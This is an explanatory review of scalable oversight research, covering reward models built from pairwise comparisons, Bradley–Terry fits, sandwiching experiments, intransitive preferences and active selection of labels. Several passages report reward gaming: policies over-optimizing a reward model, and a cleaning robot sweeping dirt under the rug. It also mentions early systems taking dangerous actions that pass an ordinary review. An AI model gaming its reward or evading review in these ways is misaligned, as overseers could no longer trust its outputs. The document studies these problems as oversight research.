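# Scalable oversight with few or non-expert human evaluators

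## Too few evaluators, or evaluators who cannot judge

Scalable oversight is the branch of AI safety research that studies how people can supervise AI systems when they cannot properly check all of the systems' work. Developers of large language models depend on human judgement both to train their models and to find out whether the training worked. An evaluator is anyone who provides these judgements, expert or not. Developers can lack good evaluators because competent people do not have time to check all the outputs, or because the outputs are too hard for anyone the developer could hire. These are different problems, but both are called scalable oversight.

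### From judgements to a trained model

In training from human feedback, a language model writes answers to a prompt, and an evaluator picks the better of two. This judgement is called a pairwise comparison. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict such judgements. They usually use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that turns the difference between two answers' rewards into the probability that one is preferred to the other. The reward model can score any answer, including answers that no person has read. Finally, the developers train the original model, called the policy, to write answers that score highly.

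The reward model is needed because the last step uses far more judgements than people can give. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) measured how far a policy could improve if an expert graded every answer directly. Performance kept rising up to roughly 100,000 graded answers. They could run this comparison only by using a strong AI model as the expert.

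A reward model is an imperfect copy of the judgements behind it, and hard training against it exposes the imperfections. The policy drifts towards answers that earn high scores for reasons the evaluators would not endorse. Over-optimization is the result: the score keeps rising while true quality stalls and then falls. Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied the effect in an artificial set-up. A large "gold" reward model took the place of the human evaluators and defined true quality, and smaller reward models learned from its preferences. As training moved the policy away from its starting point, the gold score rose roughly with the square root of the distance, then turned down. (The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ.)

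Scarce labels make the problem worse. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) found that the attainable gain in true quality grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the divergence the developer allows. Letting K grow faster than log M risks over-optimization, so a developer with few comparisons has to stop training earlier. The paper's experiments used a large model as the judge, and human evaluators may be less consistent.

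Deciding when to stop training also takes expert judgement. When Ye and Benton trained a policy against a weak grader, the expert's score for the policy peaked within a few hundred training steps, at a point that varied from run to run. The versions of their method that improved the grader only by rewriting its instructions used most of the expert samples to watch for that peak and choose between graders.

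### Too many outputs

The term "scalable oversight" first referred to the problem of having too little time to evaluate an AI system's behavior. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) describes an office-cleaning robot whose designers want it to maximize how happy the user would be after inspecting the result in detail for a few hours. Nobody can spend those hours on every training example, so training has to rely on quicker signals, such as whether the user looks pleased on walking in or whether dirt is visible on the floor. A robot can satisfy both signals without achieving the real goal by sweeping the mess under the rug. A careful inspection would reveal this, so the user is limited by time rather than by understanding.

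Amodei and colleagues proposed combining a few evaluations of the true objective with frequent evaluations of an imperfect proxy. They framed this as semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which the system sees its reward on only a small fraction of attempts but has to do well on all of them. In one variant, the system requests the reward on the attempts it would learn most from. They suggested revealing the reward on a random 10 percent of attempts as a very simple first experiment.

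Expert review usually covers only a small share of outputs. If a careful review takes one hour, a developer with 100,000 outputs and 400 hours of specialist time can have 400 outputs reviewed, or 0.4 percent. Reviewing all 100,000 would take 100,000 hours, or about fifty years of full-time work.

Developers do not simply buy the hours because expert time is expensive. In October 2026 recruiters were advertising $170 an hour for condensed matter physicists and up to $400 for civil rights attorneys to help train AI systems, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which relayed a Bloomberg report. At the physicist's rate, the 400 hours cost $68,000 and a full review costs $17 million. Quicker judgements cost less. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gathered about 3,000 judgements of legal work from practising attorneys and valued the time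 at about $48,500, or some $16 a judgement, though much of it was unpaid. Even at $16, judging 100,000 outputs once would cost $1.6 million, and the policy produces new outputs as it trains.

### Nobody who can judge

In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) gave the term a different meaning, applying it to the supervision of AI systems that may be better than people at most of the skills a task requires. In this sense, the evaluators lack ability. The specialist in the running example would spend the full hour on an output and still be unable to tell whether it was right, so buying 100,000 hours would not make the verdicts reliable.

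In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper and colleagues (2023) similarly distinguished difficulties that more care could fix from those it could not. They classed simple mistakes caused by a lack of time or attention as tractable. But people can also give poor feedback on hard examples even with perfect information and plenty of time, and they classed this as a fundamental limit.

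Research has paid more attention to evaluators who cannot judge than to a shortage of evaluators. Ye and Benton observe that much existing work deals with outputs too difficult for any human to supervise, and they chose to study the shortage for that reason. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) goes further and reports no known literature on how human reviewers could keep up with large volumes of AI output, for instance when AI systems write the code and run the experiments in AI research. That claim is a little too strong given Ye and Benton's paper, though the "expert" in their experiments was an AI model and the human side of the problem remains little studied.

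### Cost per action

In *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* (2024), Buck Shlegeris argued that the more central case is an AI system that takes many actions, any one of which people could understand if they spent long enough on it. Oversight fails in this case because understanding the actions takes too long. A good oversight technique therefore reduces the human time needed for a given quality of judgement, and does not have to explain actions that people could never otherwise understand.

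In an example from the discussion under the post, an AI system is told to fix a bug, writes and tests some code, and submits the change. The reviewer has to rate the change and decide whether it adds a vulnerability, which may require studying the surrounding code, the tests and the record of what the system did. The reviewer has to judge how good the submitted fix is, but doesn't need to know the best possible one.

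Shlegeris gives two reasons for thinking this case matters most. First, developers will have to oversee many actions, so they will need to decide how much human labour to spend on each. That amount will be far smaller than the whole project's budget, and it will limit how subtle a problem reviewers can catch. Second, Shlegeris expects much of the risk to come from early transformative systems that are not much smarter than people. It seems quite plausible that such a system could take a dangerous action that gets past an ordinary review, but implausible that the action would escape notice if the entire project budget went into examining it.

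In the running example, 400 hours over 100,000 outputs comes to 14.4 seconds each. The developer can spread the time that thinly, or spend it all on 400 outputs and leave the other 99,600 to a method that needs less human time. Shlegeris points out that the best split depends on how much a model learns from each label. If larger models learn more from each one, it may be better to collect far fewer labels and spend far more on each, so 400 one-hour reviews could be a sensible use of the time. Shlegeris posed this as an open question and offered no measurements.

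The second reason holds for systems whose individual actions a well-funded team could still understand, but it weakens as systems become too capable for that. The first reason lasts longer, because a developer with highly capable systems will still have to divide limited human attention among their actions.

An oversight process can also be too slow because its throughput is too low or its latency is too high. Throughput is the number of labels of a fixed quality that the budget allows, which is 400 in the example. Latency is the delay before a label arrives. Ten specialists with forty hours each would finish in one week what takes a single specialist ten weeks, but they would still produce only 400 labels. Hiring more specialists cannot bring a single review below an hour unless they can divide the work on it. Latency matters most when an AI agent must wait for approval before a potentially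 catastrophic action. It also hurts training that collects judgements as it goes, because by the time a label arrives, it describes the behaviour of an earlier version of the policy.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that even if assisted humans could determine whether any given action was acceptable, having them check every action would be too expensive, so cheaper AI judges have to cover the rest. Those judges are less accurate than the assisted humans and typically weaker than the system they oversee. Human oversight alone would probably prevent harm in the average case, but it could easily miss rare failures, some of which could be severe.

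### Where the two shortages meet

Some actions could be so subtle that checking one would cost more than the whole project. Shlegeris grants that for these actions, being unable to afford a check is equivalent to never being able to check.

A shortage of expert time can also become a shortage of ability much earlier, and in a more ordinary way. A specialist with 14 seconds per output has too little time to apply their expertise. They produce a weak label, a quick judgement that is wrong noticeably more often than the expert label they would have produced in an hour. The developer may not notice, since the labels still carry an expert's name.

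More money helps only when evaluators judge more accurately with more time, and in Casper and colleagues' fundamental cases they do not. A developer can find out which situation applies by giving the same evaluators more time on a sample of outputs and checking whether their accuracy improves, but this requires knowing the correct answers for that sample.

### How researchers test a method

Sandwiching is the standard answer to that difficulty. Ajeya Cotra proposed it in 2021, and Bowman and colleagues turned it into an experimental design and tried a simplified version in which people answered hard questions with a chat assistant's help. Researchers pick a task where the model is more capable than typical people but less capable than experts. The non-experts then try to get reliable work out of the model, using any technique that doesn't rely on the experts or on anything the experts have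 already written. Once the non-experts are satisfied, the experts examine the outcome and compare it with what the model does under their own careful supervision.

Cotra's example was medical advice. A language model is trained on a great deal of medical research, but also on a great deal of debunked research and amateur opinion. The challenge is for people without clinical training to get it to give only sound advice, without consulting a clinician or the medical literature. Everyone may be in the same position with more capable systems, but in this case clinicians can catch the mistakes afterwards. The aim is to find a technique that works on the first attempt, without expert correction.

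Performance gap recovered puts a number on success. It takes the gap between a baseline and the best achievable performance, and gives the share that a method closes:

(method − baseline) / (best achievable − baseline)

In Ye and Benton's short-story task, training directly on the expert's scores raised the expert's rating by 39 points on a 100-point scale. Training on the scores of a weak grader that had learned nothing from the expert raised it by about 3 points, or 8 percent of that gain. Both the 39-point gain and the 8 percent figure depend on when training on the expert's scores was stopped. Ye and Benton chose that point by hand, because long training eventually made the policy's outputs all alike.

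Their experiments also relax Cotra's rule that experts stay out until the end, by having an expert supply some labels during training. The looser design suits a shortage of time, since the developer then still has a few expert labels to use. Only the strict design imitates a shortage of ability, so good results under the looser one are weak evidence about that problem.

Both versions of the problem require a person or an answer key to establish whether work is correct. Otherwise, researchers could not distinguish a method that produces good work from one that produces work the evaluators find convincing. Over-optimization tends to produce the second kind of work. When expert time is scarce, researchers can check for this, but doing so uses the same limited hours. Ye and Benton used 100 expert samples each time they checked for over-optimization in the instruction-rewriting versions. At one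 hour per sample, four checks would use all 400 hours and leave none for training.

Sandwiching checks evaluators who lack expertise against better-qualified people, but Leike (2024) noted in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that at some point there will be no better-qualified people left to pay for labels. As one substitute, he described deliberately inserting a flaw into an output of unknown quality. Researchers then know that the altered version is very probably worse than the original, even if they cannot say how good the original was. It is hard to make the flaws natural, and if they are not, an evaluator who catches them may still miss the errors that a capable model makes by itself.

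## How pairwise comparisons become a reward model, and what the step assumes

### Why evaluators compare answers instead of scoring them

Developers of language models usually ask evaluators which of two answers is better, rather than asking them to score each answer, say from 1 to 7, and training the reward model to predict the scores. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of one- to two-second clips of simulated robots and Atari games and asked which clip was better. People found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores. In the robot tasks, training on 700 comparisons, which took people three to five seconds each, worked nearly as well as training on the true reward.

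Scores are hard to keep consistent because each person has to decide what a 5 means. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) lists this calibration problem, but adds that comparisons are more prone to other biases, such as favouring the longer answer or the one in a particular position. In *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), evaluators rated answers both one at a time and in pairs. When the researchers converted both sets of ratings into preferences, the two disagreed on 58 percent of 500 comparisons. The researchers attribute this to people attending to different qualities when they see two answers together.

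A comparison also takes longer because the evaluator must read two answers. At an hour per output, 400 specialist hours produce 400 scores, or 200 comparisons between outputs that nobody has reviewed yet. Whether comparisons are worth the extra time depends on the trait being judged. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) measured this with AI judges. For persona-related traits, about 1.6 comparison calls per answer were as reliable as seven separate scoring calls. Separate scores for general quality were already much more reliable, so comparisons had less room to improve reliability.

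Ratings and comparisons can work together. *The Benefits of Diversity* (2026) observes that it is easy to rate a piece of climate denial as harmful, but harder and more instructive to say which of two good climate explainers is better. In a simple setting with a fixed budget, collecting both ratings and comparisons gave more accurate results than collecting either alone. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) suggests using ratings first to separate good items from bad, then comparisons to rank the best ones.

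### The Bradley–Terry formula

If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two answers, the Bradley–Terry probability that an evaluator prefers A to B is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If the two rewards are equal, A has a 50 percent chance of winning. If A's reward is higher by 1, its chance is 73 percent; a gap of 2 gives 88 percent, and a gap of 3 gives 95 percent. The gap equals the log-odds, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of A's chance of winning to B's. Chess ratings work the same way in different units.

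Developers usually build the reward model from a pretrained language model, replacing its final layer with one that outputs a single number. They then train the model to make the evaluators' choices as probable as possible. This means maximizing the log-likelihood, the sum of log P(winner beats loser) over all comparisons (Liu, Shi and Sun, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2026). If evaluators preferred A to B in 7 of 10 comparisons, the sum is 7 log p + 3 log(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability that A wins. This sum is largest at p = 0.7, which means a reward gap of ln(7/3), or about 0.85. Training sets often hold only one judgement per pair, so the model has to estimate rewards from features that many answers share.

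Adding 5 to every reward changes none of the predicted preferences, so comparisons determine rewards only up to a constant. Because evaluators compare answers to the same prompt, this constant can also differ between prompts, and a reward of 3 means nothing by itself. A reward model can rank ten answers to a medical question, but the ranking could be the same whether all ten were sound or all ten were dangerous. Christiano and colleagues shifted the rewards so that they averaged zero. Ratings can supply a reference point, and *The Benefits of Diversity* treats a rating as a comparison with an imaginary item.

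The formula also implies that evaluators almost never choose the worse answer when the gap is large. At a gap of 5, they should choose the better answer 99.3 percent of the time. People make some mistakes no matter how easy the pair is, so Christiano and colleagues assumed that 10 percent of responses were random, which caps the predicted probability at 95 percent.

An older alternative, Thurstone's model of 1927, replaces the Bradley–Terry curve (the logistic function) with the cumulative normal distribution. Both models can be derived by assuming that an evaluator perceives each answer's quality with some random error and picks whichever seems better. Normally distributed errors give Thurstone's model, and errors with the slightly different Gumbel distribution give Bradley–Terry. The choice of curve matters far less than an assumption both models share, that the probability of preferring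 one answer to another depends only on the difference between their quality scores. *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) places both models in a single family defined by this assumption.

### Direct preference optimization

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a way to train the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. The method, known as DPO, still uses the Bradley–Terry formula. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, give the derivation. Ordinary training maximizes reward minus a penalty, β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the policy and a reference policy, usually the model before this stage of training. The best possible policy under that objective gives answer y to prompt x with probability

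π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(x,y) = β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

The last term is hard to compute, but it is the same for every answer to a given prompt. Comparisons cannot determine such a constant, because it cancels when one reward is subtracted from another. The developer can therefore put the remaining term into the Bradley–Terry formula and adjust the policy to make the evaluators' choices as probable as possible.

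This removes a training stage but keeps the assumptions about evaluators, and it requires more from the comparisons. Raheja and Pochhi report that methods trained on a fixed set of comparisons need that set to cover the whole range of answers a policy might write, whereas reinforcement learning on fresh answers needs it to cover only those of the best policy. A developer with few labels will find the wider coverage hard to achieve.

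### When the numbers do not add up

Suppose evaluators prefer A to B in 7 of 10 comparisons, and B to C in 7 of 10. Each result corresponds to a reward gap of 0.85. If C's reward is 0, B's is 0.85 and A's is 1.69, so the model predicts that A beats C about 84 percent of the time, even though nobody has compared them yet. (Thurstone's model predicts 85 percent.) This makes the formula valuable when labels are scarce, since the developer also learns something about other pairs from each comparison.

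If evaluators also compare A with C and split 5 to 5, the log-odds for that pair are 0, which requires A and C to have equal rewards. But the other two results put their rewards 1.69 apart, so no set of scores can reproduce all three results. In *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, Xing (2026) gives the general rule that scores reproducing the log-odds exist if and only if the log-odds sum to zero around every closed loop of comparisons. Here, the log-odds around the loop from A to B to C and back to A sum to 0.85 + 0.85 + 0 ≈ 1.69.

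Training still produces rewards. With ten comparisons per pair, the best fit is about 0.27 for A, 0 for B and −0.27 for C. The fitted model predicts that evaluators prefer A to B 57 percent of the time, B to C 57 percent and A to C 63 percent. The actual rates were 70, 70 and 50 percent, so every prediction is off by 13 percentage points.

| Pair | Evaluators' choices | Predicted from the first two pairs | Best fit to all three |
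|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 70% | 70% | 57% |
| B over C | 70% | 70% | 57% |
| A over C | 50% | 84% | 63% |

With so few comparisons, the mismatch could be due to chance. Even if a single scale held, a mismatch this large would turn up about one time in seven. With 100 comparisons per pair in the same proportions, the errors would still be 13 points, but chance would no longer be a plausible explanation.

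The result also depends on which pairs the developer asked about and how often. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) proved in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that when no scores fit the data, training finds the closest Bradley–Terry model, with each pair weighted by how often it appears. If the developer had collected 1,000 comparisons each for A–B and B–C but only ten for A–C, the model would have fit the first two results closely and missed the even split between A and C almost entirely.

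### Five assumptions about evaluators

To treat the fitted rewards as a measure of quality, a developer has to assume the following.

1. **The evaluator has a stable preference.** Occasional slips average out over many comparisons, but a standard that drifts over time, or shifts with the wording of the question, leaves no single preference to recover.
2. **Preferences fit one scale, without cycles.** More data will remove apparent cycles that come from small counts, while a genuine cycle persists however many comparisons the developer collects.
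3. **Real differences show equally strongly in every pair.** A large dataset gives an accurate win rate for each pair, but it cannot reveal whether an even split means equal quality or a large difference that evaluators failed to notice.
4. **The evaluator tends to prefer what is truly better.** Errors that favour good and bad answers equally often will cancel, whereas more data only teaches the reward model a systematic error more precisely.
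5. **Evaluators are interchangeable and err independently.** Unrelated individual mistakes average out, but shared mistakes do not, and averaging a real disagreement can produce a preference that no evaluator holds.

The developer can partly test assumption 2 by checking whether the log-odds add up, but a good fit is only weak evidence for assumption 4. If evaluators always favour confident answers by a fixed amount, the fitted rewards can include that bias and the formula will still fit perfectly. Xing represents assumption 3 with an attention multiplier, which measures how strongly a real difference in quality affects the evaluator's choice. A multiplier that is the same for every pair only stretches or shrinks the scale, but one that varies between pairs can create cycles even when the underlying quality has none.

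### How often a single scale fails

Preferences can fail to fit a single reward scale even when they contain no cycle. Shah and colleagues give an example with four cars whose fuel economies are 20, 18, 12 and 6 kilometres per litre, and whose comfort falls in the same order, so car 1 is clearly best and car 4 worst. A buyer always takes the more economical car if it is ahead by at least 10 kilometres per litre, and otherwise usually takes the more comfortable one. Car 1 beats car 2 in 6 of 8 choices and car 3 beats car 4 in 5 of 8, so the reward gap between cars 1 and 2 should be larger than the gap between cars 3 and 4. Adding the gap between cars 2 and 3 to both implies that car 1 should beat car 3 more reliably than car 2 beats car 4. But the buyer chooses car 1 over car 3 in only 7 of 8 choices and car 2 over car 4 every time, because only cars 2 and 4 differ enough in fuel economy for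 it to decide the choice.

Cycles can also appear when every evaluator is consistent. Suppose one evaluator ranks three answers A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, which is the Condorcet paradox from voting theory. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) uses the same proportions and shows that no rewards can reproduce them. If the developer asks about each pair equally often, the best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three answers the same reward, so the reward model predicts indifference on pairs where evaluators had a two-to-one preference.

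*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) shows that a reward model can match every majority preference if and only if those preferences contain no cycle. Under the paper's probabilistic model, cycles are nearly certain with at least three evaluators and many answers. That result depends on the assumed distribution of people's rankings, so actual votes are better evidence of how much cycles matter.

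Xing removed ties and rarely compared pairs from a set of Chatbot Arena votes, in which people compare answers from two language models, leaving 15,001 votes on 32 models. About 4.2 percent of the variation in the log-odds was cyclic, meaning that no set of scores could reproduce it. Sampling noise alone would have produced 2.5 percent on average, with less than a 1 percent chance of producing 4.2 percent or more, so the cycles are probably real, but small. They do not show whether individual people have cyclic preferences, because combining votes across many people and prompts can create cycles.

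A larger reward model will not necessarily help. Dong and colleagues split a reward model's error into two parts. One comes from failing to distinguish answers that evaluators treat differently, and it shrinks as the model represents answers in more detail. The other comes from conflicts that no single scale can express, and it tends to grow with detail, because more conflicts become visible. In experiments that included people's ratings of jokes and rankings of sushi, the total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. The same trade-off applies to DPO.

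### General preference models and their cost in data

A general preference model drops assumption 2 and predicts the winner of each pair without placing all answers on a single scale. The simplest is a language model that reads both answers together and outputs the probability that one beats the other. It can represent any pattern of preferences, but fully ranking K answers takes on the order of K² evaluations, and the prediction can change when the order of the two answers is swapped.

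*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) avoids both problems by giving each answer a list of numbers instead of one. In the smallest version, the list has two numbers, which define an arrow in a plane. The log-odds of A beating B equal the product of the arrows' lengths and the sine of the angle from A anticlockwise to B. Swapping the answers reverses the sign, as it should. Three arrows of equal length, spaced 120 degrees apart, form a cycle in which each beats the next. If all the arrows share the same vertical coordinate, the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry. The model processes each answer only once, so the computation grows in proportion to K. On data built to contain cycles, the model was almost perfectly accurate, while a Bradley–Terry model did no better than guessing.

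The extra freedom can make an ordinary ranking harder to represent. An arrow beats only arrows within the half-turn anticlockwise of it, so no fourth arrow can beat all three members of that cycle. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* that adding dimensions helps with particular cycles, but no fixed number is enough for every cycle. They therefore add the two models together, using an ordinary difference in reward for overall quality and an arrow term for cycles. The combined model improved accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench 2 consistently but modestly, by 1.23 percent with one small model.

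If preferences don't fit a single scale, there may also be no best answer. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) treats training as a game between two policies, each trained to produce answers that evaluators prefer to the other's. The goal is a policy that no other policy can beat more than half the time. When three answers form a symmetrical cycle, that policy gives each answer a third of the time.

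The amount of data needed depends on what replaces the single scale. Shah and colleagues studied a mild relaxation called strong stochastic transitivity, which assumes that items have a true order and that a higher-ranked item is at least as likely as a lower-ranked one to beat any third item. This accommodates the four cars and needs almost no more data than Bradley–Terry. In both cases, the average squared error in the estimated probabilities is roughly inversely proportional to the number of comparisons per item. However, the best estimator for the relaxed model takes a prohibitive amount of computation. Weaker assumptions, such as only ruling out cycles in the majority preferences, give a worst-case error nearly as large as assuming nothing.

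Models that allow cycles need more comparisons than Bradley–Terry. In *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity*, Lee and Chen (2025) analysed a broad family of these models and found that the error falls only with the square root of the number of comparisons per item, so halving it takes about four times as many comparisons, against twice as many under Bradley–Terry. They also proved that no method can achieve a better rate across the whole family. A model that allows only a few simple kinds of cycle may need fewer comparisons.

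Their tests on sports results show when the general model is worth using. In the strategy game StarCraft II, where one style of play can counter another, the general model predicted 76.6 percent of matches correctly, compared with 71.3 percent for Bradley–Terry. In professional tennis, where cycles are rare, Bradley–Terry was slightly more accurate, at 65.8 percent against 65.2 percent.

The Chatbot Arena votes look more like tennis. A developer with a few hundred expert comparisons will probably do better to keep Bradley–Terry and look for places where it fits badly. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a large-scale version of this approach that finds clusters of contradictory labels and corrects them or gives them less weight. A general preference model would reproduce the evaluators' choices more faithfully, including those they made because they missed an error.

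## How many comparisons are needed and which ones to ask for

### Votes needed to settle one pair

Suppose answer A is better than answer B, and 70 percent of evaluators would pick it. A single evaluator gives the wrong verdict 30 percent of the time, so the developer asks several and goes with the majority. If n evaluators vote independently and each picks A with probability p, A's share of the vote has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). The majority favours A with 95 percent probability when p is about 1.645 standard deviations above one half, which requires

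n ≈ 2.7 · p(1 − p) / (p − 0.5)²

About 14 comparisons are needed if 70 percent of evaluators prefer A, and about 270 if 55 percent do. Under the Bradley–Terry model, when the pair is fairly close, the number needed is roughly 11 divided by the square of the reward gap, so halving the gap quadruples it.

In the running example, 400 specialist hours allow 200 comparisons. These would settle about 14 pairs at 70 percent agreement, but not even one pair at 55 percent. If 55 percent of evaluators prefer the worse answer, 270 votes have a 95 percent chance of producing the wrong verdict.

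### Why a reward model needs fewer

A reward model needs far fewer comparisons per pair, often just one, because each comparison also changes how it scores other outputs. In the simplest version that Liu and colleagues describe, a language model turns each prompt and answer into a list of numbers, called features, and the reward is a weighted sum of them. The reward gap between two answers depends only on the weights and on how the answers' features differ. If, in forty different pairs, evaluators prefer the answer that cites its sources, training raises the weights on the features that track citation. This changes the scores of thousands of answers that nobody has compared. Some of the forty votes may be mistakes, but they average out across pairs, so the developer doesn't have to establish which answer is better in any single pair.

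There are still many weights to learn, one for each of the 4,096 features in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model or the 8,192 in the 70-billion-parameter one. With 200 comparisons and 4,096 weights, many different settings of the weights will usually fit every vote. The developer has to rely on a penalty that keeps the weights small and on pretraining having produced features that already track quality well, so no simple formula gives the number of comparisons a reward model needs.

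In an early demonstration, Christiano and colleagues trained simulated agents while people judged less than 1 percent of what the agents did. The experiments took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. About an hour of feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a task for which it is hard to write a reward function by hand. Collecting comparisons throughout training kept the agent from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward. But the evaluators were contractors who needed only a sentence or two of instruction and a few seconds per judgement. Expert judgements cost much more, and hundreds of them may not be available when each takes two hours.

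### How much one comparison tells

Active selection means choosing which outputs to have judged so that each judgement teaches the model more. To do this, the developer needs a measure of what a comparison teaches, and the usual one is Fisher information. Take a pair with reward gap g, and let p be the Bradley–Terry probability that an evaluator picks A. Let y be 1 if the evaluator picks A and 0 otherwise. The log-likelihood of the choice is

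y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)

and its slope with respect to g is y − p, the difference between the actual choice and the predicted probability. Fisher information is the average of the squared slope. This equals the variance of a yes-or-no outcome:

I(g) = p(1 − p)

A comparison provides the most information, 0.25, when evaluators split evenly between A and B. When 95 percent prefer A, it provides only 0.0475, so a developer would need more than five comparisons of that pair to learn as much about the gap between A and B as one comparison reveals for an evenly matched pair. Another vote for the favourite barely changes the estimate, because almost everyone picks it. If some evaluators answer at random, as Christiano and colleagues assumed, lopsided pairs become even less informative.

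Near-ties are the most informative pairs, but they also take the most votes to settle. After n comparisons, the standard error of the estimated gap is about 1/√(n·p(1 − p)), where p is the probability that a voter prefers a given answer. A hundred votes on a near-tie give a standard error of 0.2, compared with 0.46 at 95 percent agreement. The votes measure the near-tie's gap more precisely, but that gap may still be too small to tell which answer is ahead.

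| Evaluators preferring the better answer | Reward gap | Information per comparison | Comparisons for a majority that is right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2.94 | 0.0475 | 1 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 0.09 | 3 |
| 70% | 0.85 | 0.21 | about 14 |
| 55% | 0.20 | 0.2475 | about 270 |
| 51% | 0.04 | 0.2499 | about 6,800 |

Most of the benefit comes from avoiding pairs with very high agreement. A pair with 70 percent agreement provides more than four times as much information as one with 95 percent agreement, and an evenly split pair provides only 19 percent more than the pair with 70 percent agreement.

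The calculation so far treats each pair's gap separately. For a reward model with shared features, Liu and colleagues give the information from a comparison as p(1 − p) multiplied by the outer product of the feature difference with itself. Two nearly identical answers form a near-tie, which makes p(1 − p) large, but their feature difference is close to zero, so comparing them provides almost no information.

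Near-ties are therefore the most informative pairs only among those with equally large feature differences. Suppose two answers differ in a single feature, and evaluators prefer A 70 percent of the time. Doubling the feature difference doubles the reward gap and raises agreement to 84 percent. This lowers p(1 − p) from 0.21 to 0.13 but quadruples the squared difference, so the comparison gives about 2.5 times as much information about the weight. In this one-feature case, the most informative pair has about 92 percent agreement. With many features, the developer would look for answers that differ in many ways but seem about equally good. However, evaluators can also be most likely to miss the difference that matters in these pairs.

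### The main selection rules

Selection rules usually work in a loop. The developer starts with a pool of unjudged pairs and a reward model trained on a few comparisons. The rule scores every pair in the pool, evaluators judge the highest-scoring ones, and the developer retrains the reward model before the next round.

Uncertainty sampling picks the pairs for which the reward model's predicted probability that one output is preferred over the other is closest to 50 percent. It needs only one reward model, but it cannot distinguish pairs for which the model has good evidence of an even match from pairs for which it has no evidence. Developers can use the same idea to decide which outputs should get an expert label.

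Committee disagreement trains several reward models, each on a different random resample of the comparisons, and picks the pairs on which the models' predictions vary most. Christiano and colleagues used this rule, which they called a crude approximation, and found that it performed worse than random selection in some tasks.

Information gain also uses several plausible reward models. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, compute it as

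entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the predictions

Entropy measures how unpredictable an outcome is, from 0 bits when the outcome is certain to 1 bit when two outcomes are equally likely. If two reward models both predict 50 percent, the average prediction and each separate prediction have an entropy of 1 bit, so the gain is zero. Another vote would not help choose between the models, because their predictions are the same. If one model predicts 90 percent and the other 10 percent, the average is still 50 percent, but each separate prediction has an entropy of only 0.47 bits. The gain is then 0.53 bits, and the evaluator's choice will favour one model over the other. Uncertainty sampling would score these two pairs the same, because the average prediction is 50 percent for both.

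D-optimal design is a statistical method for planning experiments. It chooses the set of comparisons that maximizes the determinant of their summed information matrices, which shrinks the overall uncertainty about the weights. Suppose answers differ only in length and accuracy, and past comparisons have given 100 units of information about length and 1 about accuracy. The determinant is 100 × 1 = 100. One more unit about length would raise it to 101, while one more about accuracy would raise it to 200, so the method selects a comparison that gives information about accuracy. It therefore spreads comparisons across features, including some that may have little effect on which answer is better.

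Dueling bandit methods look for the best option when each trial shows only which of two options won. Double Thompson sampling, for example, draws two random sets of rewards that are plausible given the data so far, and compares the top-scoring answer from each. It soon concentrates on strong answers, which is useful for finding the best one while showing people few bad ones. InfoMax, another rule from this family, picks the pair with the most uncertain outcome, regardless of how good the answers are.

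### Tests in which selection helped

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that a rule for choosing comparisons should aim to identify the better answer in each pair, and that reducing uncertainty everywhere wastes labels. Suppose the reward gap is between 1 and 5 in one pair and between −0.3 and 0.5 in another. The first range is much wider, but it lies entirely above zero, so the developer already knows which answer is better. Their rule takes half the width of each range and subtracts the size of the estimated gap, which here is the midpoint. This gives 2 − 3 = −1 for the first pair and 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 for the second, so the rule selects the second pair for the next comparison.

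They also prove how many labels a more elaborate version needs to get every pair right with high probability. The main term depends on how hard each gap is to estimate, divided by the square of the gap, so the guarantee adapts to the actual pairs, while earlier ones covered only the worst case. They illustrate the simpler rule with 100 pairs that each test a separate feature, where 99 have a gap of 1 and one has a gap of 0.1. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a method that keeps reducing the largest uncertainty needs on the order of 10,000 labels, while their rule needs on the order of 200. Their rule needs fewer because it stops asking about the 99 easy pairs once they are settled.

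The guarantee assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that no pair is an exact tie. The elaborate version also needs a second set of labels for the comparisons it selected, because the error bounds do not hold when earlier answers influenced the selection.

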